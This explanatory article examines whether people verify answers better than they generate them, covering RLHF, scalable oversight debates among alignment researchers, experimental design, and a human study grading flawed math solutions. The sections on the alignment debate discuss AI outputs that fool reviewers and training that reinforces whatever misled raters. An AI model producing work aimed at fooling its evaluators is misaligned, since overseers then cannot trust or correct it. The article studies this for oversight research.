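# Measuring whether people check answers better than they produce them

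## What does it mean to say that checking is easier than producing?

People who work in computing, education and artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that an answer is easier to check than to produce. The usual example is sudoku, where every row, column and three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid must contain the digits 1 to 9. Filling in a hard grid can take half an hour. A reader can check a finished one in a couple of minutes, without any cleverness, by confirming that no digit repeats in any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes and that the grid matches the printed clues. AI researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap, or the asymmetry of verification, and several plans for training and supervising AI systems assume that it holds for people on much harder tasks than sudoku.

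Experiments can test this assumption once a few terms are defined. *Producing* means working out an answer from the question alone. *Checking* means judging whether a given answer, or the reasoning behind it, is right. The *ground truth* is the standard used to decide whether an answer or a verdict is right; for a sudoku, it is the rules and the clues. The *accuracy gap* is checking accuracy minus producing accuracy on the same tasks. The *time ratio* is the time to produce an answer divided by the time to check one. If a puzzler completes 70 of 100 sudoku grids correctly at 20 minutes each, and gives the right verdict on 95 of 100 finished grids at 2 minutes each, her accuracy gap is 25 percentage points and her time ratio is 10.

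### Three claims under one slogan

"Checking is easier" can mean that checking is more accurate, takes less time, or needs less expertise than producing. All three are true of a sudoku, but often only some are true of other kinds of work, so sudoku is a poor guide to them.

Checking long addition can be more accurate than doing it, even when it is no faster. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as computing it, because the checker has to add the numbers again. Suppose a clerk gets 90% of such sums right, and half of the totals she is given to check are wrong. When a total is right, hers will match it 90% of the time. When it is wrong, hers will almost never match, since two people seldom make the same mistake, so she will reject nearly all the wrong totals. About 95% of her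 verdicts will therefore be right, compared with 90% of her sums.

Checking can be faster than producing without being more accurate. A bilingual lawyer may read through a translated contract in ten minutes when the translator spent three hours on it. The lawyer needs to know both languages, as the translator did, and may still miss a mistranslated clause that he would have translated correctly himself.

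Checking can require less expertise than producing but take longer. A householder who could never repair a boiler can find out whether an hour-long repair has worked, but perhaps only by using the boiler through a winter. If the winter is mild, they may not notice that the repair was bad.

The time ratio can also fall well below 1. Wei's examples are an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write, and a novel diet that anyone can propose in a sentence but that would take years to test. Preparation can make checking faster. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to check with an answer key, and a program is quick to check with thorough tests. In both cases, Wei notes, the work is done beforehand. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 can depend on whether those earlier hours are counted.

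The gap may also have different causes in different kinds of task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), a study of language models, separates factual gaps (recognising a name one could not recall), computational gaps (the sudoku) and aesthetic gaps (seeing that a piece of prose is great without being able to write anything like it). Aesthetic judgements are hard to measure objectively, so an experiment that needs a firm ground truth will tend to leave them out, although much of what people want from AI systems is partly a matter of taste.

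### P versus NP

Arguments that checking is easier than producing often start from a question in theoretical computer science, whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" that quickly when given suitable evidence, such as a completed grid for a sudoku of any size. Most computer scientists conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, meaning that their solutions are quick to confirm but, in the worst case, slow to find. Cook (2024) illustrates the difference in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* with the product of two 1000-digit prime numbers. Confirming a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, while recovering the pair from the product is practically impossible.

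None of this settles how people perform, because the conjecture is about how computing time grows on the hardest cases of exactly specified problems, for a machine that makes no mistakes. People work on problems of ordinary size, get tired, and sometimes believe plausible wrong answers. By definition, NP also excludes the many problems whose solutions are slow to check. For instance, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will. Complexity theory is also little help with most everyday tasks, because they have no exact specification. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), gives the example of buying a fridge in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He cannot write down a test that only the best fridge for him would pass.

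### Why the claim matters for AI

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common version, raters read two answers to the same request and say which is better. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and the developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well on the predictions. Raters only have to recognise good answers, and if they do this more reliably than they write them, the trained model can end up better than its raters at the task. When raters misjudge an answer, the training also reinforces whatever misled them.

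In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that AI can take on harder tasks as it improves, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably judge does not rise with it. He expected human feedback to start failing beyond that level. His example was a model that writes an entire code base. People are not good at finding all the bugs in code, he said, but if an assistant points out a bug, along with the line at fault and an input that triggers it, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it would have been.

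Leike offered this as an example of evaluation being easier than generation, and it is one, but only for testing a single stated criticism. Searching a long answer for flaws that nobody has pointed out is a different task, and people could be good at one and bad at the other. Software specifications are also rarely complete. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents (AI systems that write software with some independence), says that verification has become the harder problem, because every available test only approximates what the user intended.

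### The dispute over alignment research

The most detailed argument about the claim concerns research. Leike's 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposed building an AI system that could speed up alignment research, with people judging its output. His argument rests partly on his own experience, as he finds it a lot easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of a good one. If this is generally true, people could have a future model generate 100 ideas, or a million, and keep the best.

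In the later talk he added everyday examples. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can pick the smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He allowed for exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. The sporting example is weaker than it looks, because the spectator can rely on a result set by the rules. Judging a chess move halfway through a game is much harder because there is no result to go by, and research usually resembles the unfinished game.

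Leike also argued that if people could not evaluate alignment proposals, good proposals by human researchers would get nowhere either, because nobody else could recognise them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, thought people were more likely to accept bad proposals than to miss good ones. In the forum thread on Leike's post, Dai wrote that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the histories of philosophy and cryptography. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that recognising a good cryptosystem is still clearly easier than inventing one, however many mistakes people make.

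Dai's answer depended on what he counted as checking. For AES, a widely used encryption standard, he included the years cryptographers spent learning which attacks a cipher has to withstand. He guessed that designing AES, given all that knowledge, took perhaps a tenth as much effort, which makes the ratio of design time to checking time about 0.1. Counting only the hours that people who already know the attacks spend examining AES itself gives a much higher ratio. Both counts are valid, but they measure different things, and the second assumes that trained checkers already exist.

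The argument from human research has a further difficulty. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay on automating alignment research, distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process behind it. Researchers who assess a colleague's paper often have good reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get things right. They may have much less reason to think this of an AI system, and then they have to judge the paper on its content alone. Carlsmith also notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good. He is more hopeful about work that experiments or formal proofs can test than about conceptual work, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it.

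Wentworth had opened his side of the 2022 thread with the more general objection that selecting proposals that please a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Of all possible ten-page documents, he argued, some would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals, and fewer would also be good. In a space that large, each extra complicated requirement exponentially shrinks the number of documents that qualify, so almost everything that looks good is bad. Another commenter gave illustrative figures of 2²⁰⁰ persuasive proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ correct ones, so a persuasive proposal picked at random would have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. Another guess in the thread was that five years of study by Christiano might cut the persuasive ones to 2¹⁵⁰, which would still leave odds of one in 2⁵⁰.

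The figures are invented, and nobody writes proposals by picking at random from everything that might persuade. Christiano made the related point that the same count would apply to human authors, yet some of them do good work. He expected fooling the reviewer to be easier than doing good work when the review is short. With a long review and informed critics looking for flaws, he thought doing good work would soon become easier, depending on the kind of work. Wentworth replied that human authors can see how they arrived at an idea and trust that process, but a reader of the finished text cannot.

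Christiano took Wentworth to be saying that evaluation is no easier than generation unless the evaluator is nearly perfect, and he thought this was obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

Leike gave some ground in the same thread. He thought the strong version of his claim was unlikely to be true. In that version, people could tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, or would at least never accept a bad one. (Rejecting good proposals matters less, because a model can always generate more.) He was optimistic about a weaker version, in which people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than people with the same assistance are at generating them.

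Checking can be easier than producing, then, and still not be easy enough. The distinction came up again in 2024, when Wentworth argued that if he researched his keyboard, carpet or fridge in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he had missed when buying it and that would have been worth paying to fix. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this shows only that checking is not easy. To show that checking is no easier than producing, Wentworth would have to argue that making a better fridge from scratch is easier than noticing the faults in his current one.

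Shah is right about the comparison, but supervising AI also depends on the absolute accuracy of the checking. Someone who can answer 5 questions in 100 and correctly judges 70 answers in 100 has an accuracy gap of 65 points, but is still wrong about 30 of the answers. Wentworth argued in the discussion under his 2024 post that if safety depends on even one property of an AI system that people cannot easily verify, that property is enough to block the plan to hand alignment work to AI.

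Both sides argued almost entirely from examples, which each could choose to suit its case. A reader of the 2024 post suggested that such different views should imply different answers to questions that someone could investigate today. Wentworth agreed that his view was "very testable, it's just very costly to test", partly because testing it would require in-depth research on many different things. Controlled experiments take less work, though they are narrower. They give people the same tasks to do and to check, and score both against a ground truth that neither side can choose afterwards.

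## What must an experiment hold equal to compare producing with checking?

The simplest experiment would give people some problems to solve and some answers to check, and subtract one score from the other. The gap could be large even if people weren't especially good at checking. The checkers might know more about the subject or have seen the problems before, or the wrong answers might be obviously wrong. Guessing also scores about 50% when people judge answers right or wrong and half are right, but almost nothing on open questions. A good design removes some of these differences, and the analysis has to correct for the rest.

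### The same people, the same problems and no repeats

If graduate students check problems that undergraduates solve, the graduates' extra training could explain the whole gap between checking and solving. Randomly assigning people to the two tasks avoids this by making the groups alike on average, but it takes a lot of participants. Alternatively, everyone can do both tasks, so that each person's checking is compared with their own solving. This takes fewer people, but using the same problem for both tasks can bias the comparison, because someone who has solved a problem already has an answer in mind when they check a proposed one.

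Research on medical examinations gives an idea of how much repeating questions can distort a comparison. Sam and colleagues (2019) gave students 50 open questions and then the same questions as multiple choice. The open questions took 82 minutes on average and the multiple-choice versions 24, a ratio of 3.42. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, point out that the students had already read the questions when they started the multiple-choice versions.

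In another study, researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination, removed the options to make short-answer versions, and put both versions into a real internal medicine exam. Each examinee got four of these questions at random, two in each form, and never the same question twice. The short-answer versions took 105 seconds on average and the multiple-choice versions 83, a ratio of only 1.27. Repeated questions in the other study are the obvious explanation for the difference between the two results, but they may not explain all of it, because the studies also used different questions and students.

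Repeating questions can distort accuracy too. In an earlier study by Sam and colleagues, some students saw the open questions first and others saw the multiple-choice versions first. Students scored higher on multiple choice overall, but the advantage was much smaller when those versions came first, presumably because the options had shown students the right answers before they reached the open questions.

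The usual solution is to rotate the problems between groups. With two tasks, this takes two sets of problems and two groups. One group solves set A and checks answers to set B, and the other group does the reverse. Everyone does both tasks, every problem turns up in both, and nobody meets a problem twice. If set B happens to be harder, it drags down solving in one group and checking in the other. The same trick works with three conditions:

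| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | solve | check a right answer | check a wrong answer |
| Group 2 | check a right answer | check a wrong answer | solve |
| Group 3 | check a wrong answer | solve | check a right answer |

Each condition occurs once in every row and once in every column, which makes the arrangement a Latin square. The order of the tasks also matters, because people warm up and then get tired. Shuffling the three sets together controls for this and stops participants from noticing that every answer in one set is wrong.

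Even with rotation, the two versions of a problem may not test the same thing. Physicians discarded 29 of Mee and colleagues' 100 questions as too ambiguous without the answer options. For example, "What is the best next step in diagnosis?" has many defensible answers unless the question lists five tests to choose from. The comparison therefore covers only the 71 questions that made sense in both forms.

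### Whose answers people check

An experimenter can get wrong answers by collecting them from people who tried the problems or by making them up. Collected answers contain real mistakes, but most of the right ones will come from easy problems and most of the wrong ones from hard problems. A checker could therefore do quite well by accepting answers to problems that look easy. The Latin square above avoids this by giving every problem a right answer for some groups and a wrong answer for others.

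An experimenter who plants an error knows exactly where it is, but the error may be much easier or harder to spot than a natural one. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a claim that the capital of France is Banana, which is much easier to reject than a claim that it is London. By planting enough obvious errors, an experimenter could create a large gap in accuracy between checking and producing on almost any topic.

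People can also check their own answers, but whatever misled them the first time may mislead them again. When the answers come from others, a comparison that holds effort equal has to include the time those people spent writing them.

### How many of the answers are wrong

If one answer in ten is wrong, a checker who accepts everything without reading it scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues handle this by subtracting the score a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict. Only accuracy above 90% then counts as skill, compared with 50% if half the answers are wrong. A balanced set leaves the most room to measure skill, but it is unlike most real reviewing, where people expect the work to be mostly sound.

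Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers in a less obvious way. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, then

accuracy = *w* × detection rate + (1 − *w*) × (1 − false alarm rate).

Suppose a strict checker flags 90% of flawed answers and 30% of sound ones, while a lenient checker flags 70% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If half the answers are flawed, both checkers are right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is flawed, the strict checker's accuracy falls to 72% and the lenient checker's rises to 88%, although neither checker judges differently.

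Psychologists separate skill from strictness with a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(90%) is about 1.28. Shares below 50% give the matching negative values. The strict checker's d′ is 1.28 + 0.52 and the lenient checker's is 0.52 + 1.28, so both are about 1.8. Someone who cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones has a d′ of 0.

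The formula assumes that the checker finds every answer more or less suspicious, with flawed answers more suspicious on average, and rejects those whose suspiciousness exceeds some cut-off. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for flawed and sound answers, moving the cut-off changes how often she rejects each kind but doesn't change d′. The measure works poorly in small experiments, because a checker who catches all five wrong answers on her list has an infinite d′ unless the experimenter adjusts the figure.

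Open questions have no detection rate or false alarm rate, so producing answers to them gives no score that can be subtracted from a checker's d′. That measure is good for comparing checkers with one another, but not for comparing checking with producing.

### Correcting for guesses

The trouble with the accuracy gap is that the two scores in it start from different places. The standard repair is to rescale each score so that chance level becomes 0 and perfection stays at 1:

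corrected score = (A − c) / (1 − c),

where A is accuracy and c is chance level. The formula comes from imagining someone who knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest. Her accuracy will be A = *k* + (1 − *k*)c, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score.

Correcting for chance can remove an apparent advantage for checking. Suppose people answer 60% of open questions correctly and give the right verdict on 80% of answers in a set where half are correct and half are incorrect, a gap of 20 points. Chance is near 0 for the open questions, so their score stays at 60%. Chance is 50% for the verdicts, so their corrected score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which is also 60%.

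The raw figure still matters to anyone who relies on the verdicts, because 80% of them are right regardless of how the checkers reached them. But it is weak evidence that checking uses an ability that producing does not.

The correction can also go too far, because it assumes that people who don't know an answer guess blindly. In Mee and colleagues' exam, students got 80% of the multiple-choice versions right and 65% of the short-answer versions. If each question had five options, the formula would cut the 80% to 75% and the gap from 15 points to 10. Yet only 1% of students, on average, chose the least popular wrong option. Blind guesses would spread evenly over the five options, so at most about 5% of students guessed blindly, which would add about one point to the score. Most of the other students who didn't know the answer probably used partial knowledge to rule out some options. That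 knowledge helps people check answers, but the formula treats some of its benefit as luck.

### What someone with no separate checking skill would score

In solve-and-compare checking, a person solves the problem and sees whether their answer matches the one shown. This takes no skill beyond the ability to solve the problem, yet it produces a respectable score on checking.

The clerk's arithmetic carries over to other problems. Someone who solves a share *p* of them accepts about a share *p* of the right answers and rejects nearly all of the wrong ones. On a balanced set, her accuracy is therefore the average of *p* and 1:

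solve-and-compare accuracy ≈ (1 + *p*) / 2.

With *p* at 60%, this comes to 80%. These are the same figures as in the example above, because correcting (1 + *p*)/2 for a chance level of 50% gives *p* back. On a balanced set, a corrected gap of zero therefore means that people checked about as well as they would have by solving the problems again. The baseline is linear in *p*, so it works for a group's average as well as for one person.

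A person who knows when she is stuck and tosses a coin over those problems also judges 80% of the answers correctly. She is right about 60% because she has solved the problems, and about half of the remaining 40% by luck. But she detects 80% of the wrong answers and flags 20% of the right ones, whereas the person who always trusts her own answer detects nearly all of the wrong ones and flags 40% of the right ones. If an experiment reports only overall accuracy, readers cannot distinguish these two people.

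The baseline assumes, among other things, that the checker and the author of the answer seldom make the same mistake. If *s* is the chance that a checker's wrong answer matches the wrong answer shown, the expected score is (1 + *p* − *s*(1 − *p*)) / 2. If a problem has a tempting wrong answer and *s* is one half, someone who solves 60% of problems would score 70% rather than 80%. Checkers who went to the same school as the author, or learned from the same faulty textbook, may do worse than the simple formula suggests.

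She also has to trust her own answer. If she defers to the answer shown in half the cases where hers differs, she accepts 80% of the right answers but also half of the wrong ones, and her score on a balanced set drops to 65%. Deferring can be sensible when wrong answers are rare. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, she will disagree with those 10 and also with 36 of the 90 right ones, so a disagreement usually means that she made the error. She would score 64% by always trusting her own answer and 90% by accepting every answer shown.

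Finally, the answers must be comparable and the answer key must be correct. Two valid proofs of the same theorem can be hard to compare because they may have almost no lines in common, and checkers who are right lose marks if the key is wrong.

A score well above the baseline suggests that people have a better way to check an answer than solving the problem again. They might substitute the proposed solution into the equation, or notice that a length is negative. A score below the baseline suggests that the answers they were shown misled them, or that they did not try very hard.

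### Verdicts, options, marks and errors

The checking task affects both the chance level and the skill involved. A right-or-wrong verdict is the simplest task, but a checker can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason and still get credit. Asking for the error's location makes this less likely, because a guess finds the one flawed line in a ten-line solution only 10% of the time. Asking for the location also makes it less useful for checkers to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, since a different final answer does not show where the other person went wrong. Comparing answers fails altogether on solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, such as those in the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning study of mathematics grading.

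Marks out of ten carry more information than right-or-wrong verdicts, but the experimenter must decide how far a mark can be from the expert's and still count as correct. If the expert gives a 5 and any mark within two points is accepted, five of the eleven possible marks qualify, and a person marking at random will be counted correct almost half the time.

Picking an option from a list is a different task again, because the checker knows that exactly one option is right and can compare them. If the answer she worked out isn't listed, she also learns that it was wrong and can try again. In Mee and colleagues' exam, guessing blindly among the five options whenever the worked-out answer wasn't listed, without trying again, would have raised the score from 65% to 72%, but students actually scored 80%.

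Exams provide by far the most evidence on format. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, pooled 303 comparisons of closed questions (those with options to choose from) and open ones, from 81 studies. Scores were 0.65 standard deviations higher on closed questions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average closed-question score is higher than about 74% of open-question scores. The advantage was nearly the same for subject knowledge (0.68), reading and writing (0.66) and mathematics (0.65). An earlier meta-analysis of reading and listening tests, by In'nami and Koizumi, also found an advantage of 0.65.

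Some of this advantage comes from the design choices already described. It was 0.88 where the open and closed questions had different wording and 0.52 where they differed only in the options, so unmatched questions seem to inflate it. It was 1.51 for true-or-false questions, where a guess succeeds half the time, and 0.60 for questions with one right option among four or five. If guessing explained all of the advantage, it should have shrunk further with six to ten options, but it was still 0.54. The estimates for true-or-false questions and for six to ten options each rely on only a handful of comparisons.

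The advantage varied widely between studies, and Breuer and colleagues also found signs that studies with small or contrary results may be missing from the literature. When the open questions were fill-in-the-blank, the pooled advantage was close to zero, although that estimate was very imprecise. Even in Mee and colleagues' exam, 13 of the 71 questions were easier without the options. Other researchers had attributed such cases to one very tempting wrong option, but Mee and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

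### Recall and recognition

Part of the advantage of closed questions probably comes from memory. Psychologists distinguish *recall*, bringing something to mind unaided, from *recognition*, knowing it when one sees it. Davidson and colleagues note that, in dual-process theories, the two depend on related but partly distinct mechanisms. The distinction fits diagnosing a disease fairly well but fits arithmetic badly, since nobody recognises the product of two long numbers.

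People can also recognise that something fits a pattern without being able to describe the pattern. In experiments on artificial grammars, participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then learn that there were rules and sort new strings by whether they follow them. *Implicit Learning* (2023), a review of this research, reports that participants typically do better than chance but cannot state the rules. Sorting strings is checking, but the matching form of producing would be writing a new string that follows the rules, rather than stating them.

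Galili and Henik (2022) made the more direct comparison in *Implicit Learning*, a Ben-Gurion University poster that shares its main title with the review. In three small experiments, people learned a rule by watching and then did both verification and generation tasks. The rule was set union, which combines two collections into one containing everything in either. People were more accurate at verification than at generation. But someone who had learned nothing could expect to score about 50% on verification and close to 0% on generation, so raw scores were likely to be higher for verification whatever people had learned.

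Galili and Henik also plotted each person's two scores against each other, with verification from 50% to 100% and generation from 0% to 100%. Under the solve-and-compare formula, a person with no separate checking skill would fall on the diagonal. Verification scores accounted for between 31% and 70% of the variation in generation scores, depending on the experiment. People who were good at one task tended to be good at the other, but even a strong correlation doesn't show how much better they are at one than the other, if at all. The same is true of the 0.67 correlation Breuer and colleagues found between scores on open and closed questions.

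In another small study, options gave no advantage. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) designed puzzles for language models and tested nine people on them. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of character strings with the last one missing. The strings followed rules along the rows and columns (for example, each might be two characters longer than the one before). In one session, people chose the missing string from eight options, and in another they wrote it themselves. Each person did 15 puzzles in each format, and together they got 43.0% right with the options and 44.4% without. Which format people did better in varied from person to person.

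Correcting for the one-in-eight chance of a lucky guess lowers the multiple-choice score to about 35%, which is about ten points below the score for writing. Nine people are too few to take that gap seriously, but the puzzles' design is a plausible reason for it. In the open version, any string that obeyed the rules counted as correct, so people could write whichever one they found easiest. People given options had to reject seven strings, each made by altering the right one until it broke a rule. Writing a valid string may well be easier than telling one apart from seven near misses.

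All the participants said they preferred multiple choice, even though it had not helped them on average. In *A multimedia effect for multiple-choice and constructed-response test items*, by contrast, students expected to do better on multiple-choice word problems than on open ones, and they did. People's sense that checking is easier is evidently not a safe substitute for measuring whether it is.

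### Time, pay and written explanations

The ratio of solving time to checking time means little without the accuracy of both. Someone who takes ten minutes to solve each problem, but one second to judge each proposed answer by tossing a coin, has a time ratio of 600. More realistically, a checker might be right 75% of the time after two minutes and 90% of the time after ten, so whether she is faster or more accurate than a solver depends on when she stops.

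The comparison is easy when one task is both faster and more accurate, as multiple choice was in Mee and colleagues' exam, with 80% right in 83 seconds, against 65% in 105 seconds for short answers. A typical medical student needs less than the extra 22 seconds to type 60 characters, the maximum answer length, so typing does not explain the whole time difference. When one task is faster and the other more accurate, the experimenter has to measure accuracy at several time limits or state how much accuracy an hour of work is worth.

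Time also matters when comparing checkers with the solve-and-compare baseline. Someone who solves each problem before judging the answer will take at least as long as a solver, so her time ratio will be 1 or a little less. If checkers match the baseline's accuracy in a quarter of the time, checking has a speed advantage even though the corrected accuracy gap is zero.

Giving both tasks the same time limit can make the comparison unfair. If problems take eight minutes to solve and two to check, a five-minute limit will lower the solving score but barely affect the checking score, so the limit will cause much of the accuracy gap. Researchers can avoid this by setting a generous limit and recording how long people take.

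Paying the same amount for each correct response also gives checkers less to gain from making an effort. If that amount is £1, a blind guess at a verdict earns 50p on average when half the answers are correct, while a blind guess at an open question earns almost nothing. Deducting £1 for each wrong verdict reduces the average gain from guessing to zero, but it may make cautious people leave questions blank. Breuer and colleagues cite research showing that people who are more willing to take risks guess more often on closed questions, while others skip them. Requiring a verdict on every answer prevents skipping. The size of the stakes may matter too. The advantage of closed questions was 0.51 standard deviations in high-stakes tests and 0.71 in low-stakes ones, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

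Written explanations help the experimenter separate lucky verdicts from informed ones, but they take time, so asking only one group for them would distort the time ratio. Asking both groups may still favor solvers. A solver can often write down the steps she has just taken, while a checker who rejected an answer because it looked far too large may have to solve the whole problem before she can explain what is wrong with it.

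## Do people grade mathematics solutions better than they solve the problems?

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 adults in the United States to solve some school-level word problems and to grade written solutions to others. Their paper is mainly about language models, but its human experiment has most of the safeguards this comparison needs. The same people did both tasks, the problems rotated between tasks, and nobody saw a problem twice. People graded solutions about as accurately as they solved problems, and grading took them less time.

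### The experiment

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They were aged 21 to 78, with a median of 38, and all had at least a secondary education. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues published with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They need only basic arithmetic, but several steps of it. One example describes a class of 24 students in which half are reading silently, a third are playing board games and the rest are catching up on homework, and asks how many are catching up. (12 and 8 make 20, which leaves 4.)

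Each participant solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each kind described below. Sun and colleagues divided 60 problems into four sets of 15 and rotated the sets through the four tasks in a Latin square, so each person's problems for each task came from a different set. Half the participants solved first and the other half graded first, so tiredness and practice should have affected solving and grading about equally.

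Participants earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct solution or accurate grade. They could use calculators, but Sun and colleagues told them they would be rejected for using AI, disabled copying and pasting, and ran scripts to detect bots. The researchers admitted only people who had completed more than 50 earlier tasks on Prolific with an approval rate above 99% and who passed three screening questions. These participants were probably more careful than typical online participants. The median session lasted 37.8 minutes, or a little over three minutes per item, including time spent on instructions.

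Graders used a written rubric and six worked examples to mark each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant accurate and complete. A grade counted as correct if a sound solution got a 3 or a flawed one got a lower mark.

### The solutions people graded

A third of the solutions were sound and came with the problems as reference solutions. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote another third, which had wrong answers. It was told to make each one look like a genuine attempt with a plausible mistake. In one example from the paper, a customer owes £18,000 and pays £3,000. The solution gives the remaining debt as £12,000 instead of £15,000, so it calculates six monthly payments of £2,000 instead of £2,500.

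The rest reached the right answer by reasoning that did not support it. Sun and colleagues call these Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) solutions. They wanted to measure how well people and models judge reasoning, separately from how well they solve problems. To make the VAIR solutions, Sun and colleagues started from a problem with a sound solution and planted one of four flaws:

| Flaw | How it works | Example |
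|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The problem no longer contains a fact that the solution uses | The problem asks only how many students are catching up on homework, but the solution still starts from a class of 24 |
| Missing reasoning | The solution skips a step | A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15 |
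| Shuffled reasoning | The steps are in an order that makes no sense | A solution about a man watching a 52-hour show begins by adding 22 hours and 11 hours, and only later works out where those figures come from |
| Circular reasoning | The solution asserts the answer in impressive language | Firefighters have raised $2,100 of their $6,300 goal in three hours. The solution invokes a "Principle of Constant Proportionality" and declares that the total must be nine hours, with no calculation |

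Gemini also wrote the circular solutions, so they and the wrong answers could differ in style from the sound solutions. A grader might have become suspicious of the style without finding the mistake. To test this on five language models, Sun and colleagues produced 240 new wrong answers in the style of the original solutions. The models still detected between 89% and nearly 100% of them, but this doesn't show whether style helped the human graders.

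### How accurate people were

The results were as follows. The intervals in the last column treat every response as independent.

| Task | Accuracy | Difference from solving | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 80.8% | | |
| Grading sound solutions | 83.1% | +2.3 points | −2.1 to +6.7 |
| Grading wrong answers | 80.3% | −0.5 points | −5.0 to +4.0 |
| Grading VAIR solutions | 74.5% | −6.3 points | −11.1 to −1.5 |

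Only the VAIR result differs clearly from solving, and there people did worse as graders. Each task has 195 × 3 = 585 responses, so the standard error of the 6.3-point deficit is

√(0.808 × 0.192 / 585 + 0.745 × 0.255 / 585) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. The interval extends about two standard errors either side.

The responses are not really independent, because each person contributed three to every task. This may matter less than it seems, since a careless participant lowers both scores and changes the difference between them little. The small number of problems is a bigger concern, since 585 responses to 60 problems is only about ten per problem in each task. If some flaws are much easier to spot than others, a different 60 problems could give quite a different result. For example, if each problem had one flawed version, and detection rates varied between those versions with a standard deviation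 of 25 points, the interval for the deficit would widen to roughly −1 to 14 points, which includes zero.

Sun and colleagues report that people were only 6% worse at grading than at solving, but this figure covers only the VAIR solutions. Averaged over all nine solutions, grading accuracy was 79.3%, or 1.5 points below solving. These results don't support the opening claim of their abstract, that people are typically stronger at evaluating reasoning than at producing it, since people were not clearly better at grading any of the three kinds of solution than at solving. The results don't refute the claim either, because it comes from psychological research on how people judge one another's arguments, which is a different task from marking homework.

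Sun and colleagues considered people's deficit small because some language models had a much larger one. GPT-5 gave full marks to 48.4% of VAIR solutions, even though leading models solved nearly all the problems. People gave full marks to 25.5%, and Claude Fable 5 to only 16.6%. The models' test included harder problems than the people's test.

The marking scale inflates the detection figures. Any mark below 3 counts as detecting a flaw, so someone who chose among the four marks at random would detect 75% of flaws, slightly more than participants detected in VAIR solutions. But that person would also mark down 75% of the sound solutions, while participants marked down only 16.9%.

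The sensitivity measure d′ combines the two rates. It is z(74.5%) − z(16.9%) = 0.66 + 0.96, or about 1.6, for VAIR solutions and about 1.8 for solutions with wrong answers. People could clearly tell flawed solutions from sound ones, and were only a little worse at it when the flawed solution's final answer was right. Both figures pool all participants because each person graded only three sound solutions, too few to calculate an individual false alarm rate. Pooling strict and lenient markers tends to lower d′, so a typical individual's d′ may have been slightly higher.

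### Did the graders solve the problems again?

The marks graders gave the three kinds of solution don't fit the pattern expected if they had simply solved each problem and compared answers. That method could otherwise have explained why grading and solving produced similar scores.

Someone who solves 80.8% of problems and grades solutions by comparing their final answers with her own would wrongly mark down 19.2% of the sound solutions and catch nearly all the wrong answers. She would accept most VAIR solutions, because their final answers match hers whenever she is right. She could catch the ones written for problems with a missing premise, because she would discover that she couldn't solve those problems. If these make up a quarter of the VAIR solutions and she catches them all, she would mark down about 39% of VAIR solutions, including the 19.2% of the rest for which her own answer is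 wrong.

| Solutions marked down | Predicted by solve-and-compare | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 19% | 16.9% |
| Wrong answer | Nearly 100% | 80.3% |
| VAIR | About 39% | 74.5% |

People caught far more VAIR solutions than they could have by only comparing answers, so they must have been reading the reasoning, as the rubric told them to. But they missed about a fifth of the wrong answers, while someone who trusted their own calculation would have caught nearly all of them.

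Shared mistakes can't fully explain why participants accepted 19.7% of the wrong answers, because participants got only 19.2% of problems wrong when solving them. Even if everyone who would have failed a problem had made the same mistake as the one in the solution they were grading, that would not quite account for all the wrong answers they accepted.

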